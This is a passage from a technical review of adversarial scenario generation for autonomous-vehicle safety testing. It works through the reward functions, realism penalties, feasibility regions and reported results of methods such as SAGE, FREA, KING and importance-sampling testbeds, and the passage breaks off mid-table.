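*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, which changes the traffic model itself instead of searching within it for each scene. SAGE starts with DenseTNT, a network that proposes many possible trajectories for a vehicle and gives each a probability, and fine-tunes it to make dangerous trajectories more likely.

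The adversarial reward depends on when the adversary first touches the tested car, t_c, in a run of length T:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}=\begin{cases}10\,(1-t_c/T) & \text{if they collide}\\ \exp(-0.2\,d_{\min}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where d_min is the smallest distance between the two vehicles in metres. A crash a quarter of the way through the run earns 7.5 points, and one three quarters of the way through earns 2.5. Nie and colleagues favour early crashes because they are usually more critical and harder to avoid. As the stopping-distance example showed, this also favours crashes that nobody could avoid, and SAGE has no equivalent of STRIVE's second search to remove them.

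The realism penalty uses one function for most of its parts:

$$S(x,c)=\ln\left(1+e^{|x|-c}\right)$$

This stays small while x is well below the threshold c and rises steadily above it. The *kinematic* part applies it to forward acceleration (with a threshold of 7 m/s²), sideways acceleration (6 m/s²) and turning rate (0.8 radians per second). The *behavioural* part penalises turning more than half a circle in total and turning quickly while almost stationary. It is meant to correct a known fault of CAT, an earlier method that picks the proposed trajectory most likely to hit the tested car. CAT sometimes produces a vehicle that spins on the spot.

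All these thresholds are set by hand. They correspond to violent driving, so a car that weaves gently for no reason receives almost no penalty. In other respects, the model SAGE starts from keeps it close to human driving.

Staying on the map is a separate condition. A trajectory is infeasible if the vehicle touches a road edge or hits a bystander. For each scene, the program samples 32 trajectories and forms up to eight pairs. A feasible trajectory always beats an infeasible one, however good the attack. Between two feasible trajectories, the one with the higher combined score for attack and realism wins if the difference exceeds 0.2. Training then minimises

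$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau^w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau^l)}\right]\right)$$

where τ^w is the winner, τ^l the loser, π_θ the model in training, π_ref the original DenseTNT, σ the logistic function and β a constant (0.05). This makes the winner more probable relative to the loser, measured against the original model.

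The map condition is strictly enforced only in these comparisons. The trained model can still propose an infeasible trajectory, and the final choice among proposals depends only on attack and realism. About 90% of trajectories were feasible during training, and a simple check at the end could remove the infeasible ones.

When the ablation removed the map condition, the model learned to take shortcuts off the road, which is a good example of reward hacking. The published penalties are consistent with a penalty of 50 points for each run in which the adversary crosses a solid line and 10 for each run in which it hits an object. If they were calculated that way, the adversary crossed a line in 23% of runs without the map condition and 2.2% with it, and hit an object in 38% of runs without it and 7.3% with it.

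Nie and colleagues argue that a weighted penalty is unsuitable here because driving through a building is invalid, not just undesirable. But the weighted penalty they tried did nearly as well, with 3.0% line crossings and 11.7% object hits by the same conversion, and its attack success rate was slightly higher (78.1% compared with 76.2%).

### Mixing two experts

The balance between attack and realism usually has to be fixed before training. SAGE lets the tester choose it afterwards. Nie and colleagues fine-tune two copies of the model, one with weights of 0.9 on attack and 0.1 on realism, and the other with the weights reversed. A mixed model then takes a weighted average of every parameter:

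$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\mathrm{real}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks normally produces nonsense, but it can work here because both experts started from the same model and have not moved far from it. The SAGE paper proves that, for every attack weight between 0.1 and 0.9, some mixture is exactly optimal in an idealised case where both rewards fall off quadratically and equally fast around their best points. For more general rewards, it proves only a bound on the loss, which grows with the square of the distance between the two experts. In the paper's tests, mixing parameters gave more realism at the same attack strength than averaging the experts' trajectories.

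The SAGE paper compares its method with several other generators on 370 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The rule-based method bends the adversary's path into the tested car's path. AdvTrajOpt optimises a trajectory by gradient steps, and SEAL combines a learned score with a set of driving skills. In the table, the tested car replays its recorded path, and the last two columns use the same conversion as before.

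| Generator | Attack success | Behavioural penalty | Kinematic penalty | Crossed a line | Hit an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 100% | 2.80 | 5.61 | 15% | 17% |
| CAT | 94.9% | 8.94 | 3.14 | 18% | 25% |
| AdvTrajOpt | 70.5% | 4.50 | 2.78 | 20% | 25% |
| SEAL | 63.9% | 3.02 | 2.42 | 23% | 27% |
| SAGE, attack weight 0 | 16.3% | 0.33 | 2.00 | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| SAGE, attack weight 0.5 | 50.4% | 0.48 | 2.06 | 1.9% | 7.6% |
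| SAGE, attack weight 1 | 76.2% | 1.43 | 2.48 | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Attack success rises gradually with the weight, without the sudden jump seen in ExamPPO. The kinematic penalties are closer to perfect than they look, because S is never quite zero. With the published weights, even a car driving straight at constant speed scores about 1.9.

A car that replays its path can't brake, which inflates the success rates. At full attack weight, SAGE hit a car trained by reinforcement learning in 28% of runs (30% for CAT), a standard car-following model in 34% (43% for CAT), and a rule-based driver that predicts collisions and slows down in 20% (18% for CAT). SAGE's attacks are about as effective as CAT's against the learned and rule-based drivers, and its advantage is in the penalties.

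Those penalties are weak evidence of realism because SAGE was trained to reduce them, while CAT and SEAL were not. SAGE was also fine-tuned on the same 370 scenes used in the comparison. As an independent measure, Nie and colleagues calculated the Wasserstein distance between generated and recorded driving, which is how much one distribution must shift to match the other. For acceleration, SAGE at full attack weight had a distance of 2.10, further from the recordings than CAT (1.56), SEAL (1.54) or AdvTrajOpt (1.75).

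They interpret this as a sign that SAGE finds coherent but statistically rare situations, but it could equally be a sign of unnatural driving. The speeds support the second explanation, because they were further from the recordings at zero attack weight (9.3) than at full attack weight (8.1), even though the search is least directed towards rare danger at zero.

### Rare or absurd?

A model of ordinary traffic gives a low probability to anything that was rare in its training data, whether that is a car driving over a verge to hit somebody or a parked car pulling out without warning. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* attributes this to the severe imbalance between normal and dangerous events in recorded data. Adding more recordings helps only slowly. The Waymo collection has about 530,000 nine-second scenes, which is about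 1,325 hours if none overlap and far too little to expect even one fatal accident.

Strictly enforcing the prior excludes realistic dangerous scenarios along with absurd ones, and relaxing it lets both back in. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes this as a recurring tension in the field. STRIVE relaxes the prior for exactly the vehicle whose plausibility is in doubt. The same difficulty arises with adversaries rewarded for imitating human drivers and with SaFeR, which samples from a traffic model.

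Likelihood can be misleading even for ordinary driving. In STRIVE's ablation, the bystanders' average negative log-likelihood was 365 when L_init kept them near their recorded behaviour and 7 when it did not. Higher values mean lower likelihood, so the model rated vehicles that stayed close to what real drivers had done as far less likely than vehicles free to depart from it. A threshold on this score would have rejected real traffic. Part of the cause is probably the step that fits latent variables to a recording, which weights matching the path a thousand times as heavily as likelihood.

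In *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing*, Dyro, Foutter and colleagues (2024) search over the weights of a behaviour model within a fixed limit. They keep changes to the weights within a radius r and exclude the directions that would most quickly worsen the model's fit to its training data. Unlike a penalty, this limit doesn't weaken when the reward for a crash grows. But they adjusted r until each of ten sample scenes contained a mild collision, so the amount of realism they gave up still depended on what it took to produce a crash. In one of their examples, the adversary takes a right turn too wide and hits traffic standing in the oncoming lane. In nearly half of their 505 crashes, the adversary started behind the car it hit.

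Another approach is to start with the crash. In *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, Kim and Choi (2026) blame simple objectives, such as STRIVE's distance term, for overly aggressive driving that ignores the map. Their method, COSTER, places a new vehicle in contact with the tested car, at a position and speed that are likely under a traffic model, and then generates the vehicle's earlier path backwards in time. Because the collision is already set, no objective has to push the adversary away from ordinary driving to cause it. This removes one source of absurd behaviour, but it doesn't ensure that the tested car could have avoided the collision.

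Unlike these methods, *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) learns from actual crashes. It starts with about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents, leaves out unavoidable collisions and unclear footage, and extracts 385 trajectories from 144 scenes. It uses these to refine a measure of how closely a trajectory resembles real unsafe driving, then uses that measure to choose the adversary's path in CAT and SEAL.

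Of the 117 manoeuvres they classed as unsafe, 83 were cases where the driver carried on without reacting, and only 20 were swerves. The sample is small and hand-picked, but it suggests that real danger often looks like ordinary driving that continues slightly too long, which a traffic model should be able to produce. The parked car remains a problem, because the new measure is only used to choose among trajectories that a model of everyday traffic has already generated.

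## Imitation of human drivers as a term in the reward

STRIVE and SAGE take the adversary's path from a model of traffic. A designer can instead let the adversary choose its own acceleration and steering, and reward it for choosing much as a human driver would. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, did this with a *naturalistic prior*, a model of ordinary driving learned from recordings. The prior is used only to calculate the reward, which falls as the adversary's actions depart from the prior.

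### Learning to drive from recordings

The recordings came from a 640 m stretch of the US-101 highway in the NGSIM dataset and from an intersection in the INTERACTION dataset. Every tenth of a second, the model receives 56 numbers describing its own car and the ten nearest vehicles within 50 m. It outputs a normal distribution over acceleration and steering.

The simplest way to train such a model is to copy the recorded action in each situation, but small errors accumulate until the car is somewhere no recorded driver went and the model has nothing to copy. Hao and colleagues instead used *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), in which "adversarial" refers to a contest between two networks, not to crashes. The generator drives in the simulator. The discriminator takes a situation and an action as input and estimates the probability D that they came from the generator rather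 than a person. The generator's reward is −log D, which is about 2.3 when D is 0.1 and about 0.1 when D is 0.9. The two networks train in turn. Because the generator drives whole runs, it also loses reward for getting into situations that are rare among human drivers.

The resulting model represents a particular kind of driver, because Hao and colleagues selected only vehicles that changed lanes from NGSIM and dropped runs that ended in a collision or off the road. They report that the discriminator's loss settled at about 0.5, which they take to mean that it could no longer distinguish the two sources. With the usual loss function, guessing would give a loss of 0.69, so some difference may have remained.

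### What an extreme action costs

The adversary's reward at step t, with the published constants filled in, is

$$R_t=\frac{d_0-d_t}{d_0}+r_c+0.02\,\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t}{25}\right)$$

where d_0 is the starting distance to the tested car and d_t the current one. The first term cannot go below −1. The collision term r_c is 1 for hitting the tested car, −1 for hitting another vehicle and 0 otherwise. KL_t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior's distribution of actions and the adversary's, and 25 is roughly its value at the start of training.

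For two normal distributions with the same spread σ, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{(\mu_{adv}-\mu_{prior})^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This is half the squared Mahalanobis distance used in adaptive stress testing, except that the expected action and the spread depend on the traffic.

Suppose the prior's mean is zero braking, σ is 1 m/s², and the adversary brakes at 4 m/s². The divergence is 16/2 = 8 units per step, or 80 units over one second of ten steps. At each step, braking at 4 m/s² is about 3,000 times less likely under the prior than under the adversary's policy, and these factors multiply across steps.

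However, each unit lowers the reward by only 0.02/25 = 0.0008, so the whole second of braking lowers it by 0.064. A crash adds 1. The braking therefore raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of a crash by more than 6.4 percentage points, even without counting the reward for closeness. If the designer raised the crash reward to 10, an increase of more than 0.64 percentage points would be enough.

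The penalty is also capped at 25 units, which the adversary reaches in this example when its acceleration differs from the expected one by 7.1 m/s². It can lose at most 0.02 in reward per step, which it can recover by being 1 m closer to the tested car if the two started 50 m apart.

The order of the two distributions may create another loophole. The published formula puts the prior first. Under the usual convention, an adversary that brakes at 4 m/s² on average, with a spread of 4 m/s², has a divergence of only 1.4, so it can reduce the penalty by driving erratically. With the order reversed, the same behaviour would have a divergence of 14.

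### What the adversary learned

Hao and colleagues compared their adversary with one trained without the imitation term in 2,000 simulated runs. A rule-based model controlled the tested car. Most of the figures are for the highway.

| Measure | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial reward only | With imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the tested car | – | 62.84% | 42.17% |
| Collisions with other vehicles | – | 9.09% | 5.79% |
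| Lane changes | – | 2,155 | 2,109 |
| Adversary's acceleration (m/s²) | −3.09 to 2.08 | −6.69 to 10.58 | −4.94 to 6.25 |
| Adversary's steering (radians) | −0.73 to 0.72 | −3.38 to 3.15 | −1.64 to 1.58 |

The term narrowed the range of acceleration by 35% and of steering by 51%. It hardly affected lane changes, which fell by 2%. (The accompanying text says that the baseline made 45 times more, which must be a slip for about 45 more.)

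The adversary still produced impossible motion. Its steering values included 1.64 radians, which, if the figures are front-wheel angles, means wheels turned 94° from straight ahead. The prior was restricted to 1.05 radians and to accelerations between −5 and 3 m/s², but Hao and colleagues deliberately set no limits on the adversary. A fixed limit like the one Kuutti and colleagues used would have removed these actions without requiring any reward tuning.

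The types of collision are better evidence for the method. Hao and colleagues sorted the crashes into ten types by direction and considered three of them counter-intuitive: T-shaped collisions, rear-to-rear collisions and very fast impacts from behind. The baseline produced all three, while the adversary with the imitation term produced none of them. Hao and colleagues did not check whether the tested car could have avoided the crashes.

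The paper's headline figure, a 44% "efficiency gain", is the increase in an equally weighted average of two scores, one for naturalness and one for adversarial strength. It does not measure computing time or the number of runs needed to find a crash. On NGSIM the average was 0.77 against 0.535 for the baseline, a gain of 44%. On INTERACTION it was 0.765 against 0.755, a gain of 1%. A gain in the naturalness score is unsurprising, since only the paper's adversary was trained to raise it.

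The separate scores in the same passage do not match these averages. If they follow the order of the datasets, they give 0.635 against 0.445 on NGSIM, a gain of 43%, but 0.645 against 0.73 on INTERACTION, a loss of 12%. The highway result holds either way, but the intersection result is doubtful.

### Small departures that add up

As with effort penalties, a sum of single-step penalties can be small even when the run as a whole is strange. Suppose that σ is again 1 m/s² and the adversary always accelerates 0.2 m/s² more than the prior predicts. The penalty is 0.02 units per step, or 2 units over ten seconds, which is a quarter of the penalty for braking at 4 m/s² for a tenth of a second. But after those ten seconds the adversary is 10 m further forward than the driver it should resemble, which could be enough to run into the car ahead. The penalty would rise as the gap closed only if the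 prior were good enough to predict braking there.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested this weakness outside adversarial driving. They compared penalties on actions with penalties on the *occupancy measure*, the distribution of situations and actions that a policy encounters over time. In one task, a few automated cars regulated highway traffic and earned reward for a high average speed. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps. In another, a program gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients and earned reward partly for saving money. The table shows performance on the true goal, in thousands, where higher (less negative) is better.

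| Penalty | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Divergence between actions | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Divergence between occupancy measures | −1.25 | −48.9 |
| Starting policy, for comparison | −2.28 | −72.6 |

In the traffic task, the penalty on actions worked almost as well as the other penalty. In the insulin task, it did not improve on the starting policy, because slightly smaller doses added up to dangerous glucose levels. Steering an adversary into a crash may resemble either task, so these results show only that the penalty on actions could fail there.

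Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a different divergence, χ², often worked better. If a policy makes an event 1,000 times more common than the starting policy does, the Kullback–Leibler divergence weights that event by about 7 (the logarithm of 1,000), while χ² weights it by about 1,000. A large reward is therefore much less likely to offset the penalty for a rare extreme act.

Hao and colleagues estimated occupancy measures with a discriminator, much like the one in GAIL, but used only the generator's action distributions to judge the adversary. If they had retrained the discriminator on the adversary's own runs, they could also have used it to penalise the adversary for reaching situations that human drivers avoid.

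More recent tests support the same conclusion, though they concern ordinary simulated traffic with no adversary. *RLFTSim* (2026) found that rewarding the realism of whole simulated runs improved realism more than rewarding closeness to the recorded paths. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) varied the weight of a divergence penalty. When the weight was too small, the policy drifted far from the model trained on recordings and its performance fell. An adversary has a stronger incentive to drift because it earns reward for events that are rare in the recordings.

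The prior is also least reliable in the situations the adversary is most likely to create. Just before a crash, the cars are closer together than in almost any recording, and Hao and colleagues had removed the collisions from their recordings. If the prior predicts a wide spread of actions in unfamiliar situations, the penalty becomes weak. With σ at 3 m/s² instead of 1, the penalty for braking at 4 m/s² is 0.9 units rather than 8, if the adversary's distribution has the same σ. If the prior is narrow but wrong, the penalty may instead discourage an ordinary human reaction.

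*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses the first of these cases theoretically. When an imitator's predictions of human behaviour are uncertain, it has to assign some probability to many odd actions, and an optimiser can then choose among them for a modest penalty. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action only the probability it can be confident of and may select no action at all. The equivalent in a driving test would be to stop a run once the prior no longer has relevant data. This would make the results more trustworthy but probably discard many of the crashes.

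### Starting from recorded frequencies

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, used recordings from instrumented cars in Michigan to estimate how often a tested car would crash in ordinary traffic. Their data covered highway driving in dry daylight at 20 to 40 m/s. For each traffic situation, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 actions: a left lane change, a right lane change, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². In the naturalistic environment, simulated vehicles choose actions at random with these frequencies.

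Crashes are as rare there as on the road, so the program makes dangerous actions more common. It first calculates the *criticality* of each action u in situation s:

$$V(u\mid s)=P(u\mid s)\times P(\text{crash}\mid s,u)$$

An action's criticality is its frequency in the recordings multiplied by the chance that it leads to a crash, which is estimated with a stand-in model of the tested car. An action that nobody took in the recordings has zero criticality, however dangerous it is, so the program never selects it.

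At each one-second step, the vehicle with the highest total criticality, if any is above a threshold, chooses its action from

$$q(u\mid s)=\varepsilon P(u\mid s)+(1-\varepsilon)\frac{V(u\mid s)}{\sum_{u'}V(u'\mid s)}$$

and all other vehicles keep to the recorded frequencies. The program altered only about 1.7% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres for one tested car and 1.5% for another.

To recover the ordinary crash rate, the program multiplies each crash by P/q for every altered choice in the run. Suppose one driver in 1,000 would cut in at a given moment, and this is the only dangerous action. With ε at 0.5, the simulated driver cuts in about half the time. A crash that follows counts as about 0.002 of a crash, so the average crash rate over many runs matches the rate in the naturalistic environment.

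Each test covered 400 m. For the first tested car, the method needed about 87,000 tests to reach a set precision, compared with 44 million in naturalistic traffic. For the second, it needed 23,000 instead of 141 million. The estimated crash rates were one per 513,000 miles for the first car and one per 1.54 million miles for the second.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose how often the most critical vehicle should make its dangerous manoeuvre. They discarded data from moments when nothing dangerous could happen, which removed over 99% of the steps in most of their highway experiments. The adversary's reward is not a payment for crashes. It comes from the statistical variance of the crash estimate:

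$$r(x)=-\mathbb{1}_{\text{crash}}(x)\,W_{\pi}(x)\,W_{b}(x)$$

Here x is a run, the indicator is 1 if the run ended in a crash, and the two W factors are the run's weights under the policy in training and under the policy that collected the data. A crash is penalised most when it is fairly likely in ordinary traffic but the adversary rarely tries it. Training therefore makes such crashes more common in the test. An absurd crash with a tiny weight brings almost no benefit.

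This reward gives zero to every run without a crash and a negative score to every crash, so an adversary that collects its own training data can score well by keeping crashes out of that data. Feng and colleagues observed that training this way led to underestimates of the crash rate. They solved the problem by collecting the data with a fixed policy that attempted the dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 1%.

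In the basic highway experiment, the trained environment produced about 3.2 crashes per 1,000 tests, roughly 20,000 times the naturalistic rate. After reweighting, the rate of each type of crash matched the naturalistic rate, and the number of tests needed fell from 190 million to 91,000. Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks, with simulated traffic fed to its software. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary simulated traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

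### What reweighting cannot correct

The weights correct for the extra danger that the designers added, but not for errors in the traffic model. Feng and colleagues define "unbiased" as agreement with that model. If the model's drivers cut in once in 1,000 opportunities and real drivers do so once in 10,000, crashes after cut-ins are weighted ten times too heavily. More runs make the estimate more precise but do not remove this error. For the track tests, the team replaced its data-based traffic model with a simpler one, so those crash rates are weaker evidence about real roads.

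Actions missing from the model receive no weight. No vehicle in the 2021 highway study brakes harder than 4 m/s², so a fault that appears only when the car ahead makes an emergency stop could go unnoticed.

The model can also contain implausible motion. In both studies, every lane change takes one second. To move 3.6 m sideways and straighten up again in that time, a car needs a sideways acceleration of at least 14 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can produce. A tested car therefore has less time to react to a cut-in than it would on a road. Reweighting does not correct this error, because the same fast lane changes occur in the naturalistic environment.

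The crash totals also include collisions in which another vehicle hits the tested car from behind. Including them is right for a crash rate, but the totals don't separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

Another experiment in the 2023 paper shows how much depends on the reward. The network controlled the eight nearest vehicles directly and earned 20 points for any crash. In one run, a car cut in ahead of the tested car, a second moved across from behind on the left, and a third accelerated from behind on the right until the tested car was surrounded. Each of these moves is common on a highway, but three drivers rarely combine them to trap a fourth. A model that treats drivers' choices as independent, as the 2021 model does, cannot measure how unusual the combination is.

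### Drivers who misjudge risk

*Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) points out that real road users do not try to cause collisions. In *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023), Liu, Gao and colleagues trained an adversary that is rewarded for driving fast without crashing but estimates the danger inaccurately.

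The tested car travels at 20 m/s and changes lanes in front of the adversary, which approaches at 20 to 30 m/s from up to 80 m behind and controls only its acceleration. Half of the adversary's reward is for speed and half for avoiding a collision. *Cumulative prospect theory*, a description of how people make risky choices, supplies the misjudgement. It replaces a probability p with

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\eta}}{\left(p^{\eta}+(1-p)^{\eta}\right)^{1/\eta}}$$

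At η = 0.9, a 90% risk counts as about 88%. At η = 0.1, it counts as about 0.3%.

Liu, Gao and colleagues ran four adversaries from the same 1,600 starting conditions, which they divided into three zones. In the *hesitant* zone, the adversary starts close behind and much faster, so a crash happens only if it slows down instead of passing. In the *crazy* zone, it starts far behind with little extra speed, so it has to accelerate aggressively to hit the tested car. The *reasonable* zone contains all the other starting conditions. The table gives the share of runs in each zone that ended in a collision.

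| Adversary | Hesitant | Reasonable | Crazy | Total collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, no misjudgement | 56.7% | 2.3% | 0% | 168 |
| Hostile, rewarded only for crashes | 100% | 100% | 76.7% | 1,392 |
| Misjudges risk, η = 0.1 | 2.7% | 68.6% | 2.5% | 323 |
| Misjudges risk, η = 0.9 | 11.9% | 31.3% | 0% | 167 |

These shares imply that the zones contained about 280, 430 and 890 starting conditions. About nine in ten of the crashes at η = 0.1 were therefore in the reasonable zone, compared with three in ten for the hostile adversary.

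But the zones classify a run only by where it starts, so they don't measure how the adversary then drives. The hostile adversary caused a crash from every reasonable start, about 430 in all, while the one with η = 0.1 caused about 290. A tester who ran the hostile adversary only from reasonable starts would get a perfect score on this measure, even if it drove as aggressively as before. Liu, Gao and colleagues drew the zone boundaries themselves and say that the boundaries would change from case to case.

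The extreme setting, η = 0.1, is also a poor model of a person because it gives a 1% risk more weight than a 50% risk. This contradicts the assumption, in the paper's argument for stable training, that weight always rises with probability. No comparison with recorded drivers shows which value of η, if any, describes real misjudgement. The reward is still a useful idea, because an adversary that loses reward by crashing has no reason to chase the tested car.

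The influence of the starting position suggests searching for dangerous initial scenes instead of changing the behaviour model. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) takes this approach by generating the initial scene. The simulated drivers' behaviour remains as plausible as their model, but the initial scene can itself make a collision unavoidable for the tested car. The paper also reports that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning mainly found the failures of one driving policy, and that the results did not transfer to policies not used in the fine-tuning.

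## FREA: attacking only while the tested car can still escape

A natural-looking attack can still be unavoidable, because whether the tested car can escape depends on the timing. Suppose the adversary pulls out of a side road at 2 m/s², a normal rate for everyday driving. A tested car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 16 m to stop. If it is 35 m away when the adversary starts to move, it can stop about 19 m short, but if it is 15 m away and has no room to swerve, it will crash. The adversary accelerates the same way in both cases. A good naturalistic prior would give the late start a lower likelihood, but likelihood falls gradually and doesn't mark the point at which escape becomes impossible.

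*FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods which balance attack against naturalness set no upper limit on the attack. FREA sets this limit at the edge of the largest feasible region (LFR), beyond which no driving policy can keep the tested car safe. The adversary learns to attack inside the region, and training is supposed to make it back off outside.

### Scoring a state by its best possible outcome

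The mathematics comes from Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, who developed it for controllers that must never break a safety limit. They start from a violation function h(s), which is positive when a state breaks the limit and zero or negative when it doesn't. The *feasible value function* is then

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}\,h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

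The maximum is over the moments of a run and the minimum is over driving policies, so the value is the smallest worst-case violation that any driver could achieve from that state. The LFR contains every state where this value is zero or less.

In the stopping-distance example, let h be 1 minus the gap to the stationary obstacle in metres, so that coming closer than 1 m breaks the limit. From 25 m away at 15 m/s, the best driver brakes at once and stops 9 m short, so the value is −8 and the state is in the LFR. From 10 m away, even the best driver hits the obstacle, so the value is 1. From 16.5 m away, the best driver stops 0.4 m short, which avoids a collision but is still infeasible because the gap is under 1 m. With a limit of 0.3 m, the same state would be feasible.

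Each driving policy also has its own feasible region. Software that takes one second to react and starts 25 m from the obstacle will hit it, so that state is outside the software's own region but inside the LFR. Testers look for such states, where the software fails but a better driver would not.

Zheng and colleagues contrast their condition with the more common *soft constraint*, which keeps the expected total of violations below a limit. A soft constraint can be met even if an occasional run ends in disaster, as long as most runs are safe. The condition on V applies to every state separately. It is also easier to learn than a rule that the total violation must be exactly zero, because a neural network seldom outputs exactly zero, but V can be well below zero inside the region, which leaves room for error.

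### Learning the region from 300,000 interactions

The minimum over all driving policies is hard to observe because each simulated run shows only what one policy achieved. *SaFeR* points out that runs in which the tested car follows a fixed policy reveal only part of the LFR. FREA therefore uses a stored dataset of 300,000 interactions to estimate the LFR before it trains the adversary.

The method learns a second function, Q, which scores an action a of the tested car in state s. It repeatedly moves Q towards

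$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\}$$

where s' is the next state and γ is slightly below 1. The score is thus roughly the larger of the present violation and the smallest worst-case violation achievable from the next state. Repeating the update carries the warning of a crash back to earlier and earlier steps.

In principle, V is the lowest Q over all possible actions. But a network can give absurdly low scores to actions that never occur in the data, and taking the minimum would select exactly those errors. Zheng and colleagues instead fit V to the recorded actions with a lopsided loss,

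$$L(u)=\left|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u>0)\right|u^2,\qquad u=Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)$$

With τ at 0.8, an action that scores below V has four times the weight of one that scores above it. This pulls V towards the low end of the recorded scores, which represents the better drivers.

The estimated region can only include escapes that resemble something in the data. If nobody in the dataset swerved onto an empty verge, states that require it will probably count as infeasible. The estimate also assumes that other vehicles will behave as they did in the data, but FREA then trains an adversary that may drive quite differently. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the region depends on the tested car's controller, so it reflects the controller's ability to recover as well as what is physically possible.

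### A reward for reaching a place

FREA also drops collision as the adversary's goal. In a 2024 talk on the method, Chen, Lei and colleagues said, "Collision is the consequence, not the objective." They observe that real drivers are trying to get somewhere, and that danger arises when aggressive drivers head for the same place.

The program picks the closest eligible vehicle within 25 m of the tested car and gives it a goal, which is a possible conflict point on the tested car's route. Its reward at each step is

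$$r_t=d_{t-1}-d_t+15\,r_t^{\mathrm{collision}}+15\,r_t^{\mathrm{finish}}$$

where d is the distance from the adversary to its goal. The first two terms reward progress, the last is a bonus for arriving, and the remaining term covers collisions.

Without discounting, the progress terms add up to the adversary's starting distance from its goal minus its final distance, whatever path it takes. An adversary that starts 20 m away earns 20 points by reaching the goal, and driving in circles adds nothing. Knox and colleagues' circling agent, by contrast, could keep earning reward by circling.

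This reward is the same whether the adversarial driver arrives well ahead of the tested car or so late that the tested car can't stop. A driver rewarded for reaching the conflict point may still cause an unavoidable crash on the way, so FREA also needs the feasibility limit.

### The switching rule

Training uses the *advantage* of each action, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more frequent. FREA calculates the advantage in one of two ways:

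$$A=\begin{cases}A_r(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } V_h^*(s_t)\le 0 \text{ and } V_h^*(s_{t+1})\le 0\\ -A_h^*(s_t,a_t^{AV}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the current and next states are both feasible, the adversary learns from A_r, the advantage under the goal-based reward. Otherwise it learns from −A_h*, where A_h* = Q_h* − V_h* is the tested car's feasibility advantage. The formula printed in the paper omits the minus sign before A_h* and would train the adversary to make the violation worse. The talk includes the sign, so the omission is presumably a misprint.

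Including the next state matters because the adversary's own move helps determine whether the tested car leaves the region. If V were exact, A_h* could never be negative, because V is the lowest score any action can achieve. A move that took the tested car out of the region would then have an advantage of zero at best, however much progress the adversary made towards its goal.

The formula gives the adversary less guidance once the tested car is outside the region. Zheng and colleagues use the same term to teach a controller which of its own actions leads back to safety. In FREA the adversary learns, but the action in the second line is the tested car's. If both vehicles choose their actions at the same moment, the adversary's choice doesn't affect the number it receives at that step, so on average it cannot learn from that number which choice is better. If the program follows the published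 formula, the adversary probably learns mostly at the edge of the region, where its own move determines which line applies.

### KING, a search with no limit on the attack

The methods compared in *FREA* include KING, the source of the three-part cost function described earlier. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) optimises every acceleration and steering action of up to four adversaries in a 20-second scene. A run fails if an adversary leaves the road or hits another adversary.

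KING calculates how an adversary's actions affect the search objective through the vehicles' motion but ignores how they affect the tested car's decisions, which makes each iteration faster. Across 240 searches in CARLA, KING found a valid collision in 82.5%, compared with 68.3% for the best gradient-free method.

The cost function does not require that the tested car can still escape. Hanselmann and colleagues checked afterwards whether it could, by having a rule-based expert with full information about the scene drive in its place. With four adversaries, the expert could not solve about 20% of the scenes. About 80% of scenes ended in a collision, so the expert could find no solution for roughly a quarter of the collisions.

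Even the solvable scenes can be fragile, because the adversaries' paths are fixed once the search ends. Hanselmann and colleagues trained the tested car further on ordinary driving, without any attacks, and its collision rate on a held-out set of KING scenes fell from 100% to 57%. Some of the original crashes therefore depended on the car being in a particular place at a particular moment.

### Collision rates in Town05

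Chen, Lei and colleagues used Town05, one of CARLA's maps, to compare FREA with KING and with two versions of their own adversary. Both versions use the goal-based reward, but one has no feasibility limit and the other receives a fixed penalty when the tested car is in an infeasible state.

| Adversary | Main aim | Use of the learned region | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KING | Closeness to the tested car | None | 76.67% |
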